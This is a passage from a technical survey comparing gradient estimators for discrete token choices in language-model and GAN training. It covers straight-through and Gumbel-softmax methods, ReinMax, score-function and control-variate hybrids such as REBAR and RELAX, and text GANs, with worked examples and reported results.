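*Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (2023) explains the error. The exact gradient on logit $i$ is $p_i \sum_j p_j (r_i - r_j)$, a weighted sum of the gains from switching from each other token $j$ to token $i$. On average, the straight-through estimator replaces each gain $r_i - r_j$ with a linear extrapolation from the slope at $j$. In the example, switching from B to A gains 1, but extrapolating from the slope at B gives a gain of 10. Switching from A to B loses 1, but extrapolating from the slope at A gives a gain of 8. Both extrapolations are positive because some mixtures of the two tokens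 score higher than either token alone, with an even mixture scoring 2.75.

Further training doesn't correct this. For this reward, the average straight-through gradient equals the gradient of $f(p)$, the reward of a plain soft token. Following it leads to the maximum of $f(p)$, where the policy writes A with probability 5/9 and B with probability 4/9. The real expected reward rises only from 0.5 to 0.56, although always writing A would earn 1.

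Without the last term, $f$ is linear and the slopes are (1, 0, 0.5) everywhere. Every draw then gives exactly (1/6, −1/6, 0), with no bias and no noise. So the estimator works better the closer the reward model is to linear between the tokens the policy chooses among. The coefficient 9 is deliberately large, but training on real text doesn't directly keep such terms small.

### No estimator is always the least noisy

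In the same example with the linear reward, the straight-through estimator has zero variance, while the score-function estimator has a variance of 1/18 even with a baseline. With the ridge, the straight-through variance is 10/3, which is 60 times the score-function's. Raising the coefficient from 9 to 900 would not change the score-function estimate, because it depends only on the rewards of real tokens. The relaxed estimates depend on slopes, which can be arbitrarily large or small without changing those rewards. So neither kind of estimator has the lower variance in every case.

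Early experiments fit this, although they measured the final loss instead of the variance. Jang and colleagues trained networks to predict the bottom half of a handwritten digit from the top half, using images from the standard MNIST dataset. The networks had two layers of 20 discrete units with 10 options each. The Gumbel-softmax reached a loss of 59.0, its straight-through version 59.7, the plain straight-through estimator 61.8 and a score-function estimator 73.1.

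Maddison and colleagues compared relaxation with stronger score-function methods. One of these, VIMCO, draws several samples and sets each sample's baseline using the others, much like the method Lambert describes for language models. In models of whole images, the score-function methods did better in every comparison with linear layers, while relaxation did better in nearly every comparison with nonlinear layers. On the half-digit task, relaxation did better with one or five samples, but VIMCO did better with 50, scoring 51.8 against 53.4 in the smaller network (lower is better). Extra samples seem to have helped the score-function method more, which is relevant to language models because developers commonly draw several responses to each prompt.

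### Repairs to the single-token estimators

Later work has reduced either the noise or the bias. The Gumbel-Rao estimator, from *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020), reduces the noise. Many different noise vectors $g$ lead to the same winning token, and the reward model receives the same input for all of them. The estimator therefore draws the token first, then draws many noise vectors that would have produced it and averages their derivatives. The reward model runs only once. By the Rao-Blackwell theorem, this averaging does not increase the variance, and it leaves the estimator's expected value, and therefore its bias, unchanged. The paper reports better results on a parsing task and on an image model, with gains that were "sometimes modest" but larger at low temperatures and with small batches.

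*Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* introduces ReinMax, which replaces the one-ended extrapolation with the average of the slopes at both ends to reduce the bias. In the ridge example, the slope at B predicts a gain of 10 from switching to A, and the slope at A predicts a loss of 8 from the same switch. Their average, a gain of 1, is correct. ReinMax doesn't need a second run of the reward model. It applies the straight-through formula twice to the same slopes, once with the probabilities $p$ and once with the midpoint between $p$ and the sampled one-hot vector, then takes twice the midpoint result minus half the ordinary one. Averaged over the three possible draws, this gives exactly (1/6, −1/6, 0).

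Wang and Bui (2026) point out in *Beyond ReinMax* that averaging the two slopes is the trapezoid rule for estimating an area. It is exact when the slope changes at a constant rate, as in the ridge example, but not otherwise. If the last term of $f$ is changed to $9\,y_1 y_2 (y_1 - y_2)$, which is also zero for every real token, the reward along the path from B to A falls, rises above both ends and falls again, with a slope of −8 at each end. ReinMax's average gradient is then (−5/6, 5/6, 0), which pushes the best token down and the worst one up. Wang and Bui explain that more accurate rules are impractical because Simpson's rule would need the reward's slope at a mixture halfway between two tokens, and a cubic fit would need second derivatives.

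ReinMax also adds noise. In one of Wang and Bui's tests its gradient had a standard deviation of 7.4, against 2.7 for the straight-through estimator. They propose two successors. ReinMax-Rao replaces the noisier of the two terms with a Gumbel-Rao estimate, which lowers the variance and adds some bias. ReinMax-CV uses the difference between two Gumbel-based estimates as a control variate, a correction that should average to zero, and it falls between the other two in both bias and variance. (REBAR and RELAX apply a similar correction to a score-function gradient.)

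Wang and Bui tested all of these on MNIST with variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few variables and then reconstruct it. Here are the test losses for three of the six sizes they tried:

| Discrete variables × options each | Straight-through | Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | ReinMax | ReinMax-Rao | ReinMax-CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 8 | 137.0 | 128.7 | 127.3 | 126.6 | 126.6 |
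| 24 × 4 | 113.6 | 103.8 | 102.3 | 103.3 | 102.5 |
| 8 × 64 | 115.5 | 106.0 | 103.4 | 102.8 | 103.0 |

ReinMax improved on the plain straight-through estimator by at least 9.7 at every size. One of the two successors beat ReinMax at five of the six sizes, but by at most 0.7, and the Gumbel-Rao step makes an estimator about three times slower. ReinMax-Rao did best where each variable had the most options, so Wang and Bui suggest that low variance matters more than low bias in large problems. But the networks had at most 30 variables with at most 64 options each, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, hundreds or thousands of times in a row.

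### Noise in long sequences

Jang and colleagues note that the variance of a score-function estimate grows in proportion to the number of dimensions in the sample. This happens because the same reward multiplies the update for every choice. Suppose a response has $T$ tokens, each drawn independently from its own copy of the three-token example, and the reward is the average over the tokens. Each token is responsible for a fraction $1/T$ of the reward, but its update is multiplied by the whole reward, which also depends on the random draws of all the other tokens.

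With a baseline of 0.5, the variance of the gradient estimate for a response of $T$ tokens is exactly $2T - 1$ times the squared norm of the true gradient. This ratio is 1 for one token and 1,999 for 1,000 tokens, where averaging about 2,000 responses would reduce the noise to the size of the gradient. If each token were credited only with its own part of the reward, the ratio would be 1 for a response of any length.

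Because the reward here is linear, the straight-through estimator gives the exact gradient at every position from a single response.

### Bias in long sequences

That advantage depends on the tokens being independent. In a language model, each token depends on the ones before it, so a relaxed gradient has to pass back through the whole chain. Bengio and colleagues warn that the straight-through gradient is guaranteed to have the right sign for a single layer of units, but not when it passes back through several. Successive tokens raise the same difficulty, as a small model of copying shows.

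There are two tokens, A and B. The first token's logits are equal. After that, the model tends to repeat itself: if A has share $y$ of the previous token, A's logit exceeds B's by $3(2y - 1)$. For real tokens this means copying the previous token with probability 95%. The reward is 1 if the last token is A and 0 if it is B, and a mixture earns A's share, so the reward is linear and all the bias comes from the generator. The gradient on the first token's logit for A is then:

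| Tokens after the first | True gradient | Straight-through | Soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.068 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.0050 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.092 | 0.0000005 | 14.4 |

The straight-through estimator and soft tokens both give the exact gradient for a single token. After ten more tokens, the straight-through gradient is about 170,000 times too small and the soft-token gradient is about 160 times too large. At each step, the true effect of the previous token on the next one is the difference between two probabilities, 0.95 and 0.05, or about 0.9. The straight-through estimator replaces this difference with the slope at a real token, which is only 0.27 because the model is confident there and its probabilities barely respond to a small change. With soft tokens, the slope is measured at an even mixture, where the probabilities respond most, and is 1.5.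 The chain rule multiplies the slopes from each step, so the errors multiply too.

In this example, a score-function estimate with a baseline of 0.5 is always either 0.25 or −0.25. The estimate is noisy but unbiased, and averaging about 630 samples would reduce the standard error to 10% of the true gradient for the longest case.

Lowering the temperature of a Gumbel-softmax would reduce the bias, but the large derivatives at near-ties would also multiply from step to step. At a temperature of 0.1, one near-tie contributes a factor of up to 2.5, and ten in a row would contribute up to about 9,500, before counting the derivatives of the network itself. Such runs are rare, but more common than if near-ties were independent, because a near-tie passes an ambiguous mixture to the next step, which makes another near-tie more likely. The resulting gradient is usually close to zero and occasionally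 enormous, so it is of little use to an optimiser.

### Learning where to divide text

*You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (Dauncey and Wattenhofer, 2026) reports a direct comparison on long sequences. Language models normally use a vocabulary fixed before training. Dauncey and Wattenhofer instead trained a network to read raw bytes and decide after each one whether to end a token there. Each sequence was 4,096 bytes long and so required 4,096 yes-or-no choices. A penalty kept the average token near five bytes long, and the reward was how well the network predicted the bytes that followed.

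The plain score-function gradient was too noisy to learn from, so they made three changes. They subtracted an early prediction, made before the token boundaries could affect it, to remove the part of the reward that reflects how hard the text is. They multiplied later rewards by 0.99 for each byte of distance, which adds a little bias but means the learning signal for each choice comes mainly from the next hundred bytes or so rather than thousands. They also subtracted the batch average at each position.

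With these changes, the score-function method beat two earlier methods based on straight-through gradients. The models had 147 million parameters, and the measure is the number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen web text:

| How the model divides the text | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced boundaries | 1.376 |
| Straight-through (Nawrot and colleagues) | 1.372 |
| Straight-through (H-Net) | 1.386 |
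| Boundaries from a standard tokenizer | 1.299 |
| Score-function | 1.297 |

The straight-through methods did about as well as evenly spaced boundaries, while the score-function method matched a standard tokenizer and learned to place boundaries at spaces. On Python code, with 90-million-parameter models, the score-function method reached 0.568 bits per byte, compared with 0.769 for H-Net.

This is good evidence that a score-function method can beat straight-through gradients over thousands of choices, but the task suited the method. Each choice had only two options, and a new reward arrived at every byte, which made discounting effective. A reward model usually gives one score for a whole response. Dauncey and Wattenhofer also mention that straight-through methods have worked well for routing tokens between parts of a network, where each token requires too many decisions for a score-function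 estimate.

### Many tokens without a chain

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Di[M]O*, studied image generators that produce all their tokens in one pass. Their sequences ran from 128 to 4,096 image tokens, but no token feeds into another, so errors can't multiply along a chain. They argue for plain soft tokens (which they call soft embeddings) over the score-function gradient and the straight-through Gumbel-softmax. In their analysis, soft tokens have a small bias and very low variance, the score-function gradient has no bias but very high variance, and the straight-through Gumbel-softmax is high in both.

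The case for a small bias rests on a bound. If $f$ has a curvature of at most $L$, then

$$\big|f(\tilde e) - \mathbb{E}[f(e)]\big| \le \frac{L}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|e - \tilde e\|^2,$$

where $e$ is the embedding of a sampled token and $\tilde e$ is the soft token. When the generator puts probability $1-\varepsilon$ on one token, the right-hand side shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Zhu and colleagues found that their generators were usually this confident.

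However, the bound applies to the value of the reward, while training follows its gradient. In the ridge example, suppose the policy writes A with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and B with probability $\varepsilon$. The true expected reward is $1 - \varepsilon$, and the soft token's reward is about $1 + 8\varepsilon$. These values converge as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, consistent with the bound. But making B more likely lowers the true expected reward and raises the soft token's reward, so the soft-token gradient points the wrong way however small $\varepsilon$ is.

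Their argument against the straight-through Gumbel-softmax also has a gap. As the temperature falls to zero, the mixture in the backward pass becomes one-hot, so its distance from the real token in the forward pass goes to zero. They attribute the method's bias mainly to this distance, which doesn't support their claim that the bias persists in that limit. The bias left at low temperatures is the error of the trapezoid rule, because the method, like ReinMax, uses only the slopes at the two ends. That error is zero for the original ridge reward.

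The experimental evidence for soft tokens is stronger than the theoretical support. In a direct comparison, soft tokens gave better images than the straight-through Gumbel-softmax throughout training. One generator's score on GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts, rose from 0.42 to 0.51 when reward gradients were passed through soft tokens. The slower model it was trained to imitate scored 0.48. Training on the reward alone could produce over-saturated images, so Zhu and colleagues kept the imitation loss too.

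Zhu and colleagues doubt that this setting carries over easily to text. A few wrong tokens often ruin a sentence, even when the same number would leave a picture recognizable. If a generator draws all the words of a sentence independently, it has to be almost certain of every word for the sentence to make sense. Ordinary language models avoid this problem by choosing each word based on the words already drawn, but that brings back the chain of dependent samples.

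## REBAR and RELAX: correcting a score-function gradient with a relaxed one

Two methods use control variates to combine noisy score-function gradients with biased relaxed ones, producing an estimate that is unbiased and less noisy. *REBAR* (Tucker, Mnih and colleagues, 2017) uses a relaxed reward to cancel part of the score-function noise. *Backpropagation through the Void* (Grathwohl, Choi and colleagues, 2017) introduces RELAX, which replaces the relaxed reward with a trained network.

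### How a control variate works

Suppose a program estimates the average of $h$ by sampling, and a related quantity $g$ has a known average. The program can use

$$h - \eta\,\big(g - \mathbb{E}[g]\big)$$

instead of $h$. The bracket averages to zero, so the estimate stays unbiased for any scale $\eta$. The variance is lowest at $\eta = \mathrm{Cov}(h,g)/\mathrm{Var}(g)$, which leaves a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the original variance, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $h$ and $g$.

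For a score-function gradient, $g$ comes from a *surrogate* $c(y)$, a guess at the reward:

$$\big(r(y) - c(y)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) + \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(y)\big]$$

In the three-token example the rewards are 1, 0 and 0.5. Let the surrogate guess 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4. Its exact gradient is (0.133, −0.1, −0.033), and the estimates are:

| Sampled token | Reward minus surrogate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
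| A | 0.1 | (0.200, −0.133, −0.067) |
| B | −0.2 | (0.200, −0.233, 0.033) |
| C | 0.1 | (0.100, −0.133, 0.033) |
| Average | 0 | (0.167, −0.167, 0) |

The average is exact even though the surrogate's value is wrong for every token. The variance is 1/150, compared with 1/18 for a baseline of 0.5. (A baseline is the special case where $c$ is the same for every token, so its gradient is zero.) A surrogate that swapped A and B, with values 0, 1 and 0.5, would also give the right average, but with a variance of 2/9.

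A baseline that predicts the reward more accurately doesn't always reduce the variance of the gradient. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives the model's current success rate as the best control variate for a right-or-wrong reward, but it does so by minimising the squared difference between reward and baseline, not the gradient's variance. *ABC* (Pan, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) gives a counterexample with two possible answers. If the model picks the right one with probability 0.9, subtracting 0.9 from the reward gives 64 times the variance of subtracting nothing, while subtracting 0.1 removes the variance. *Variance-Optimal Control Variates for Learning with Black-box Feedback* (Zhao, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a similar problem when several choices depend on the same parameters. In its example with two yes-or-no choices, exact predictions of each choice's value leave a variance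 of 3/64, while deliberately shifted predictions leave none.

### REBAR step by step

With three tokens, one can calculate the surrogate's gradient exactly. A layer of 200 binary units has $2^{200}$ possible outputs, so Tucker and colleagues needed a surrogate whose average gradient is easy to estimate. They chose the reward $f$ of the Gumbel-softmax mixture, which has a pathwise gradient. For a single token, the procedure is:

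1. Draw noisy logits $z$, which give both a token $b$ and, at temperature $\tau$, a Gumbel-softmax mixture $m(z)$.
2. Draw a second noisy vector $\tilde z$ from those that would also have produced $b$, and turn it into a mixture $m(\tilde z)$.
3. Evaluate the reward at $b$ and at both mixtures, and compute

$$\big[f(b) - \eta f(m(\tilde z))\big]\nabla \log p(b) + \eta\,\nabla f(m(z)) - \eta\,\nabla f(m(\tilde z)).$$

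Step 2 is easy to carry out using waiting times. The winner's waiting time has the same distribution whichever token wins. Every other token's time is the winner's time plus a new independent wait drawn at that token's own rate.

The second sample is there because a simpler version, with only $z$, has to multiply the relaxed reward by $\nabla \log p(z)$, the score of the noisy logits. That score is much noisier than $\nabla \log p(b)$. Tucker and colleagues report that the simpler version reduced variance but didn't beat existing methods.

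To see why the estimate is unbiased, let $C(b)$ be the average of $f(m(\tilde z))$ for a given token. The average of $f(m(z))$ over all noise is then $\sum_b p(b)\,C(b)$, and by the product rule

$$\nabla \sum_b p(b)\,C(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[C(b)\,\nabla \log p(b)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla C(b)\big].$$

The left side is the average of the term REBAR adds, and the right side is the average of the two terms it subtracts, so the three cancel on average and leave the ordinary score-function gradient. REBAR would therefore still be right on average for the ridge reward, which pushed the straight-through estimator in the wrong direction, no matter how misleading the mixtures' rewards are.

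The scale $\eta$ and the temperature $\tau$ don't affect the estimate's average either. Training can therefore adjust both by gradient descent on the squared size of the estimate, since that is the only part of the variance that can change when the average is fixed. Choosing the temperature for a plain Gumbel-softmax means trading bias against variance, but here it only means minimizing variance.

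### RELAX: a learned surrogate

REBAR needs a differentiable reward, and it uses that reward's values at mixtures, which Grathwohl and colleagues describe as "essentially undefined behavior". RELAX keeps the formula but replaces $\eta f(m(\cdot))$ with a neural network $c_\phi$:

$$\big[f(b) - c_\phi(\tilde z)\big]\nabla \log p(b) + \nabla c_\phi(z) - \nabla c_\phi(\tilde z)$$

The same cancellation makes this estimator unbiased for any surrogate $c_\phi$, even an untrained one. Only the surrogate has to be differentiable, so the reward can be a unit test or a human rating. Grathwohl and colleagues train the surrogate to minimise the variance of the gradient estimate directly, rather than to predict the reward. For tasks with many steps, they give the surrogate the current state and a relaxed version of the current action.

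### Results on small networks and games

Tucker and colleagues first tested REBAR on one binary choice $b$ with a loss of $(b - 0.45)^2$. Always choosing 0 is best, but a relaxed $b$ can equal 0.45, where the loss is zero. As a result, the Gumbel-softmax settled on a random choice, while REBAR learned to choose 0. Grathwohl and colleagues moved the target to 0.499, which makes the losses for 0 and 1 almost equal, and RELAX did best. However, a single binary choice is a weak test of variance reduction, because the right constant baseline removes all the noise from its score-function gradient.

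The main experiments used networks with layers of 200 binary units. Tucker and colleagues compared REBAR with NVIL, a score-function method with a learned baseline. These are their training scores on MNIST digits, where higher is better:

| Task and network | NVIL | Gumbel-softmax | REBAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole digits, one linear layer | −112.5 | −111.3 | −111.6 |
| Whole digits, two linear layers | −99.6 | −99.6 | −98.8 |
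| Whole digits, nonlinear | −102.2 | −102.8 | −101.1 |
| Half digits, one linear layer | −69.2 | −65.5 | −65.2 |
| Half digits, two linear layers | −68.9 | −66.9 | −61.7 |
| Half digits, nonlinear | −54.1 | −47.0 | −46.4 |

On whole images, REBAR had the lowest variance of the unbiased methods, with especially large reductions in linear networks. But it took twice as much computation per step as NVIL, and averaging two NVIL samples would use the same computation and halve NVIL's variance. Better training scores didn't always lead to better test scores. For whole digits with the nonlinear network, REBAR scored −100.7 on test images, behind NVIL (−100.0) and the Gumbel-softmax (−99.5).

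RELAX improved on REBAR's training scores in all six of Grathwohl and colleagues' comparisons, by 0.06 to 2.9. The gain in speed was larger. In models with one linear layer, RELAX matched REBAR's best validation score after 531 passes through MNIST, compared with 857 for REBAR, and after 566 passes through Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, compared with 2,086. They also compared RELAX with A2C, a score-function method whose baseline is a learned prediction of future reward, on two simple control games. RELAX solved Cart-pole in 472 episodes on average, compared with 1,152 for A2C, and Lunar Lander in about 69,000, compared with 162,000.

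Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) cast doubt on results of this kind in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*. They examined several methods whose baselines depend on the action as well as the state, and found that in common benchmarks the learned baselines didn't reduce variance any further than baselines that depend only on the state. The gains in earlier papers came from subtle details of the code. This made the general approach less promising, though it doesn't show that RELAX's gains were spurious.

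### Attempts on text

Balagopalan, Ravaut and colleagues (2018), in *ReGAN*, tried both methods on sequences of tokens. They trained a small generator against a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated sequences from real ones and whose output served as the reward. The vocabulary had five symbols, and the only rule was to alternate between "x" and an arithmetic operator. With three-symbol sequences, RELAX learned faster than REINFORCE and had lower variance. With fifteen symbols it did slightly worse, the variance measurements were very noisy, and Balagopalan and colleagues called the results inconclusive. They planned to move on to real text, but there seems to be no published follow-up. (*TaylorGAN* (2020) also adds the discriminator's gradient to a score-function update for text, but with a different formula.)

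In October 2026 Zhao and colleagues used RELAX as a baseline with a language model, Llama-3.2-3B. The model chose tools for another AI agent by filling four slots, each with one of four options, and the reward was 1 if the agent completed the task and used every tool it was given. Their own control variate learned faster than the standard methods, including RELAX. But choosing among 256 configurations is very different from writing a long answer.

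So there is little evidence that these hybrids fail on language models. Researchers seem not to have tried them on responses of hundreds or thousands of tokens. But there are good reasons to expect little benefit from them.

### Why the hybrids suit long responses badly

One reason is the amount of computation required. In a chain of choices, REBAR's most direct form needs a relaxed continuation after every choice. A response of 1,000 tokens would need about 500,000 soft tokens, with gradients through all of them. Tucker and colleagues also describe a version that needs less computation because it uses one relaxed path for the whole chain, but they warn that this path eventually diverges from the discrete one. In text, the surrogate would then be scoring something quite different from what the model wrote. *Improved Gradient-Based Optimization Over Discrete Distributions* (2018) presents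 a variant of RELAX that needs about 40% less computation, but this wouldn't make much difference here.

A diverging path also lowers the correlation the method depends on. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, equivalent to averaging about five samples, while a correlation of 0.5 leaves 75%, equivalent to only 1.3 samples. A hybrid that doubles the computation needs a correlation above 0.71 to reduce variance more than drawing a second response would.

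RELAX can avoid the relaxed path by using a separate surrogate at each token, which reads the real text so far and a relaxed version of the next token. But then most of the noise is out of its reach. Take the earlier example with 1,000 independent tokens, where the reward is the average over tokens, and suppose every prediction is perfect:

| Subtracted from the reward at each token | Variance ÷ squared gradient |
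|---|---|
| Average reward | 1,999 |
| Expected reward given the text so far | 1,000 |
| The same, plus the effect of the current token | 999 |
| The same, plus the effects of all later tokens | 0 |

A perfect surrogate for the current token reduces the variance by only 0.1%, because nearly all the remaining noise comes from the random choice of later tokens. This may partly explain why Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues found so little benefit from baselines that depend on the action. The effect is less extreme in real text, because a few tokens can determine whether an answer is right.

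The baseline that Lambert describes, the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt, is an alternative that takes little computation. *VarGrad* (2020) reports a better trade-off between variance and computation for an estimator of this kind than for REBAR or RELAX. The estimator has no surrogate to train, but the tests were on probabilistic models, not language models.

### Control variates in current language-model training

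Simple control variates are common in language-model training. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) subtracts the average reward of the other sampled chains of thought. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides by the number of successful responses, which invalidates the usual argument for baselines, so it instead subtracts the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over all the responses, which has an expected value of zero. According to *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025), many RLHF libraries also use a control variate to estimate the KL divergence.

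The recent method most similar to RELAX is ABC (September 2026), which needs no relaxation. A second network, the *critic*, predicts the effect of every token in the vocabulary at once, so the program can calculate the correction term exactly, as in the three-token example. ABC also subtracts the predicted effects of all later tokens, as in the last row of the table above.

Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics, using a critic with 8 billion parameters. A baseline that predicts the reward from the text so far cut the variance of the first update by about 30%. ABC cut it further for two of the models but not for the 1.7-billion-parameter one, where the critic made a few extreme errors. On the MATH500 test, the smallest model scored 53.2%, compared with 47.4% for a version of GRPO. The largest scored 78.5%, compared with 80.3% for that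 version of GRPO.

ABC needed only 100 updates, compared with about 6,000 for GRPO, but each ABC update used 8,192 responses. That came to about 0.8 million responses, half as many as GRPO used, although training the critic beforehand took another 8.2 million. Pan and colleagues did not compare the total compute used by the two methods. They found that the critic's token-level predictions explained less of the reward for larger models, probably because those models' choices are more predictable.

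## Text-generating adversarial networks trained with each gradient

Several years before RLHF became common, researchers tried both gradients on text with a reward from a *generative adversarial network* (GAN). A GAN trains two networks against each other. The *generator* $\pi_\theta$ produces samples, and the *discriminator* $D$ estimates the probability that a sample is real data and not the generator's work:

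$$\min_\theta \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{real}}\big[\log D(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log(1 - D(y))\big]$$

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks in 2014, and the method's early successes were with images. Pixel values are continuous, so backpropagation can carry the discriminator's gradient through a generated image to the generator's weights, which gives a pathwise gradient.

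For text, the generator is usually a language model, the real data is human writing, and $D(y)$ is the reward. The discriminator is a learned reward model, except that training keeps updating it on the generator's latest output. Sampled tokens block its gradient from reaching the generator, just as they block a reward model's.

Researchers tried GANs for text because they suspected a flaw in *likelihood training*, the ordinary method of teaching a model to predict the next word of human text. The model only continues human writing during training, but afterwards it has to continue its own, so small errors might accumulate. Researchers call this *exposure bias*. A GAN avoids it because its generator trains on text it wrote itself.

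### The pathwise line

Kusner and Hernández-Lobato (2016), in *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution*, passed Gumbel-softmax mixtures to the discriminator. They trained on 5,000 strings of at most 12 characters, such as "x+x-x/x", in which "x" alternates with an arithmetic operator. They lowered the temperature from 5 to 1 over the first half of training. They presented the work as a proof of concept and reported loss curves and samples but no quality scores. A few samples came close to the training data, but many broke its only rule, alternation, as in "\*+-x/x-".

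Part of the trouble may come from how they prepared the real strings. They blurred each string by giving the correct character at each position a probability of about 0.9 and then adding Gumbel noise. A wrong character ends up with the largest weight 10% of the time, so about 72% of the 12-character "real" strings had at least one wrong character. The discriminator was therefore learning from examples that often broke the grammar.

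In *Adversarial Generation of Natural Language*, Rajeswar, Subramanian and colleagues (2017) trained a generator without sampling tokens. The generator turned random noise into a probability vector for each position, and the discriminator took these vectors directly as input. It received real text as one-hot vectors. To produce readable text, they chose the most likely word at each position.

When a generator was trained against an ordinary discriminator on a toy grammar with 248 rules, 99% of its five-token sentences were valid, but none of its 11-token sentences were. Replacing the discriminator with a *Wasserstein critic*, which outputs an unbounded score that can change only gradually with its input, raised the share of valid 11-token sentences to 98%. An ordinary discriminator with a penalty on steep gradients reached 96%, so limiting steepness seems to have mattered more than changing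 the objective.

On five-character lines of Chinese poetry, Rajeswar and colleagues' generator achieved a best BLEU-2 score of 0.878, based on the single characters and pairs it shared with real poems. They compared this with 0.738 for SeqGAN, the main score-function system, and 0.693 for likelihood training. But real poems had scored only 0.746 in the SeqGAN experiments. If the scores are comparable, the generator outscored real poetry, probably because it overused common pairs of characters. Its English was uneven. After training on a large news corpus, it produced both "An opposition was growing in China" and "Independence Unit have any will MRI in these Lights".

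RelGAN (Nie, Narodytska and Patel, 2019) returned to the Gumbel-softmax. It used a stronger generator, with a memory that let it relate distant words, and a discriminator that compared several embeddings of each sentence. Its reported BLEU scores on news text were higher than those of the best score-function GAN of the time. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) reports that RelGAN did better than random without likelihood pretraining, but needed that pretraining to match an ordinary language model.

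### Recognising a mixture without reading it

Rajeswar and colleagues identified a weakness in their own design. The discriminator can separate real text from generated text without learning anything about language, because real text consists of one-hot vectors and generated text consists of mixtures. The sum of squares $\sum_i y_i^2$ is enough to distinguish them, since it is 1 for a one-hot vector and less for any mixture.

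Suppose the discriminator rewards that sum. Its gradient on the logit of word $i$ is

$$2p_i\Big(p_i - \sum_j p_j^2\Big).$$

For a generator that gives three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the gradient is (0.12, −0.048, −0.072). It raises the probability of the word that is already most likely, whether or not that word fits the sentence.

The Wasserstein critic leaves this clue in place, but it keeps the discriminator's output from going flat once the two kinds of input are fully separated. The generator therefore still receives a gradient, and Rajeswar and colleagues found that this was enough in practice. Their generator could also become more confident with little loss of variety, because its variety came from the noise at its input. The same pressure toward confidence would directly reduce variety in a language model that draws each word from its own probabilities.

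Another remedy is to give the discriminator something other than words. An and Liu (2019), in *Towards Diverse Paraphrase Generation Using Multi-Class Wasserstein GAN*, generated paraphrases with the Gumbel-softmax but gave the discriminator the generator's internal states, which are continuous for both real and generated sentences. A score-function gradient avoids the problem because the discriminator receives ordinary tokens from both sources.

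### SeqGAN and its successors

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, treated the discriminator's probability as a reward and trained the generator with REINFORCE. The discriminator could only judge finished sequences, so they used *rollouts* to estimate how much each token contributed:

1. Pretrain the generator on real text by likelihood, then pretrain the discriminator on real and generated text.
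2. Generate a sequence. After each token, have the generator complete the sequence $N$ times from that point.
3. Score the completions with the discriminator, and use the average as that token's reward.
4. Update the generator, retrain the discriminator on fresh samples, and repeat.

Averaging over completions reduces the noise from later tokens. But the computation grows with the square of the sequence length, as it does with REBAR's relaxed continuations. A sequence of 20 tokens requires generating $190N$ extra tokens.

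Yu and colleagues first tested SeqGAN on artificial data from a randomly initialised network, which they called the oracle. Because they knew the true distribution, they could measure how improbable each generated sequence was under the oracle (lower is better). SeqGAN scored 8.74, likelihood training 9.04, and a version with BLEU as the reward 8.95. They then trained models on 16,394 Chinese quatrains and asked 70 experts whether a person had written each of 60 poems. The experts said yes for 60% of the real poems, 54% of SeqGAN's and 42% of those from likelihood training. The gain over likelihood training was smaller on Barack Obama's speeches, where BLEU-4 rose from 0.416 to 0.427.

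These are good results for 20-token texts, but the method did much worse on longer sentences. A SeqGAN sample from a later news dataset begins "You only certainly might not rush it down for those circumstances".

The successors mostly changed the reward. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) explain in *Neural Text Generation* that a discriminator much stronger than the generator scores every generated text near zero, so score-function updates barely change the generator. RankGAN therefore ranks texts against each other instead of classifying them. LeakGAN also gives the generator access to the discriminator's internal features as it generates text.

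MaliGAN changes the reward to $D/(1-D)$, with an instructive consequence. An ideal discriminator outputs $D = p/(p + \pi_\theta)$, where $p$ is the probability of the text in human writing, so the new reward is $p/\pi_\theta$. Putting this into the score-function formula gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{p(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big],$$

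which is the gradient of likelihood training. With a perfect discriminator, MaliGAN would use a second network and many samples to get a noisy estimate of something that ordinary training computes directly from human text. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues, who present this identity, hope that an imperfect discriminator might do better, because it can generalise to texts that the training data don't cover.

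### Why the generator collapses

GANs often suffer from *mode collapse*, in which the generator produces only a few different outputs. One cause is the objective, whichever gradient is used. While the discriminator is fixed, the generator's expected reward is the average score of all possible texts, weighted by the generator's probability of producing each one. The generator maximises this average by putting all the probability on the highest-scoring text.

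Suppose human writing consists of two equally common sentences, and the generator writes the first 60% of the time. An ideal discriminator scores the first sentence $0.5/1.1 = 0.45$ and the second $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$. These scores correctly favour the second sentence, but if the generator trains against them for long without the discriminator being updated, it will write only that sentence.

By then, updating the discriminator helps little. If the generator writes the first sentence only 0.1% of the time, the new discriminator scores it at nearly 1 and the second at 0.33. But the exact gradient on the first sentence's logit is the product of the two sentences' probabilities and the difference in their scores, which is about 0.0007. Even a perfect estimate of that gradient, by either method, would restore the missing sentence very slowly. A score-function method would also have to draw the sentence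 first, which takes a thousand samples on average.

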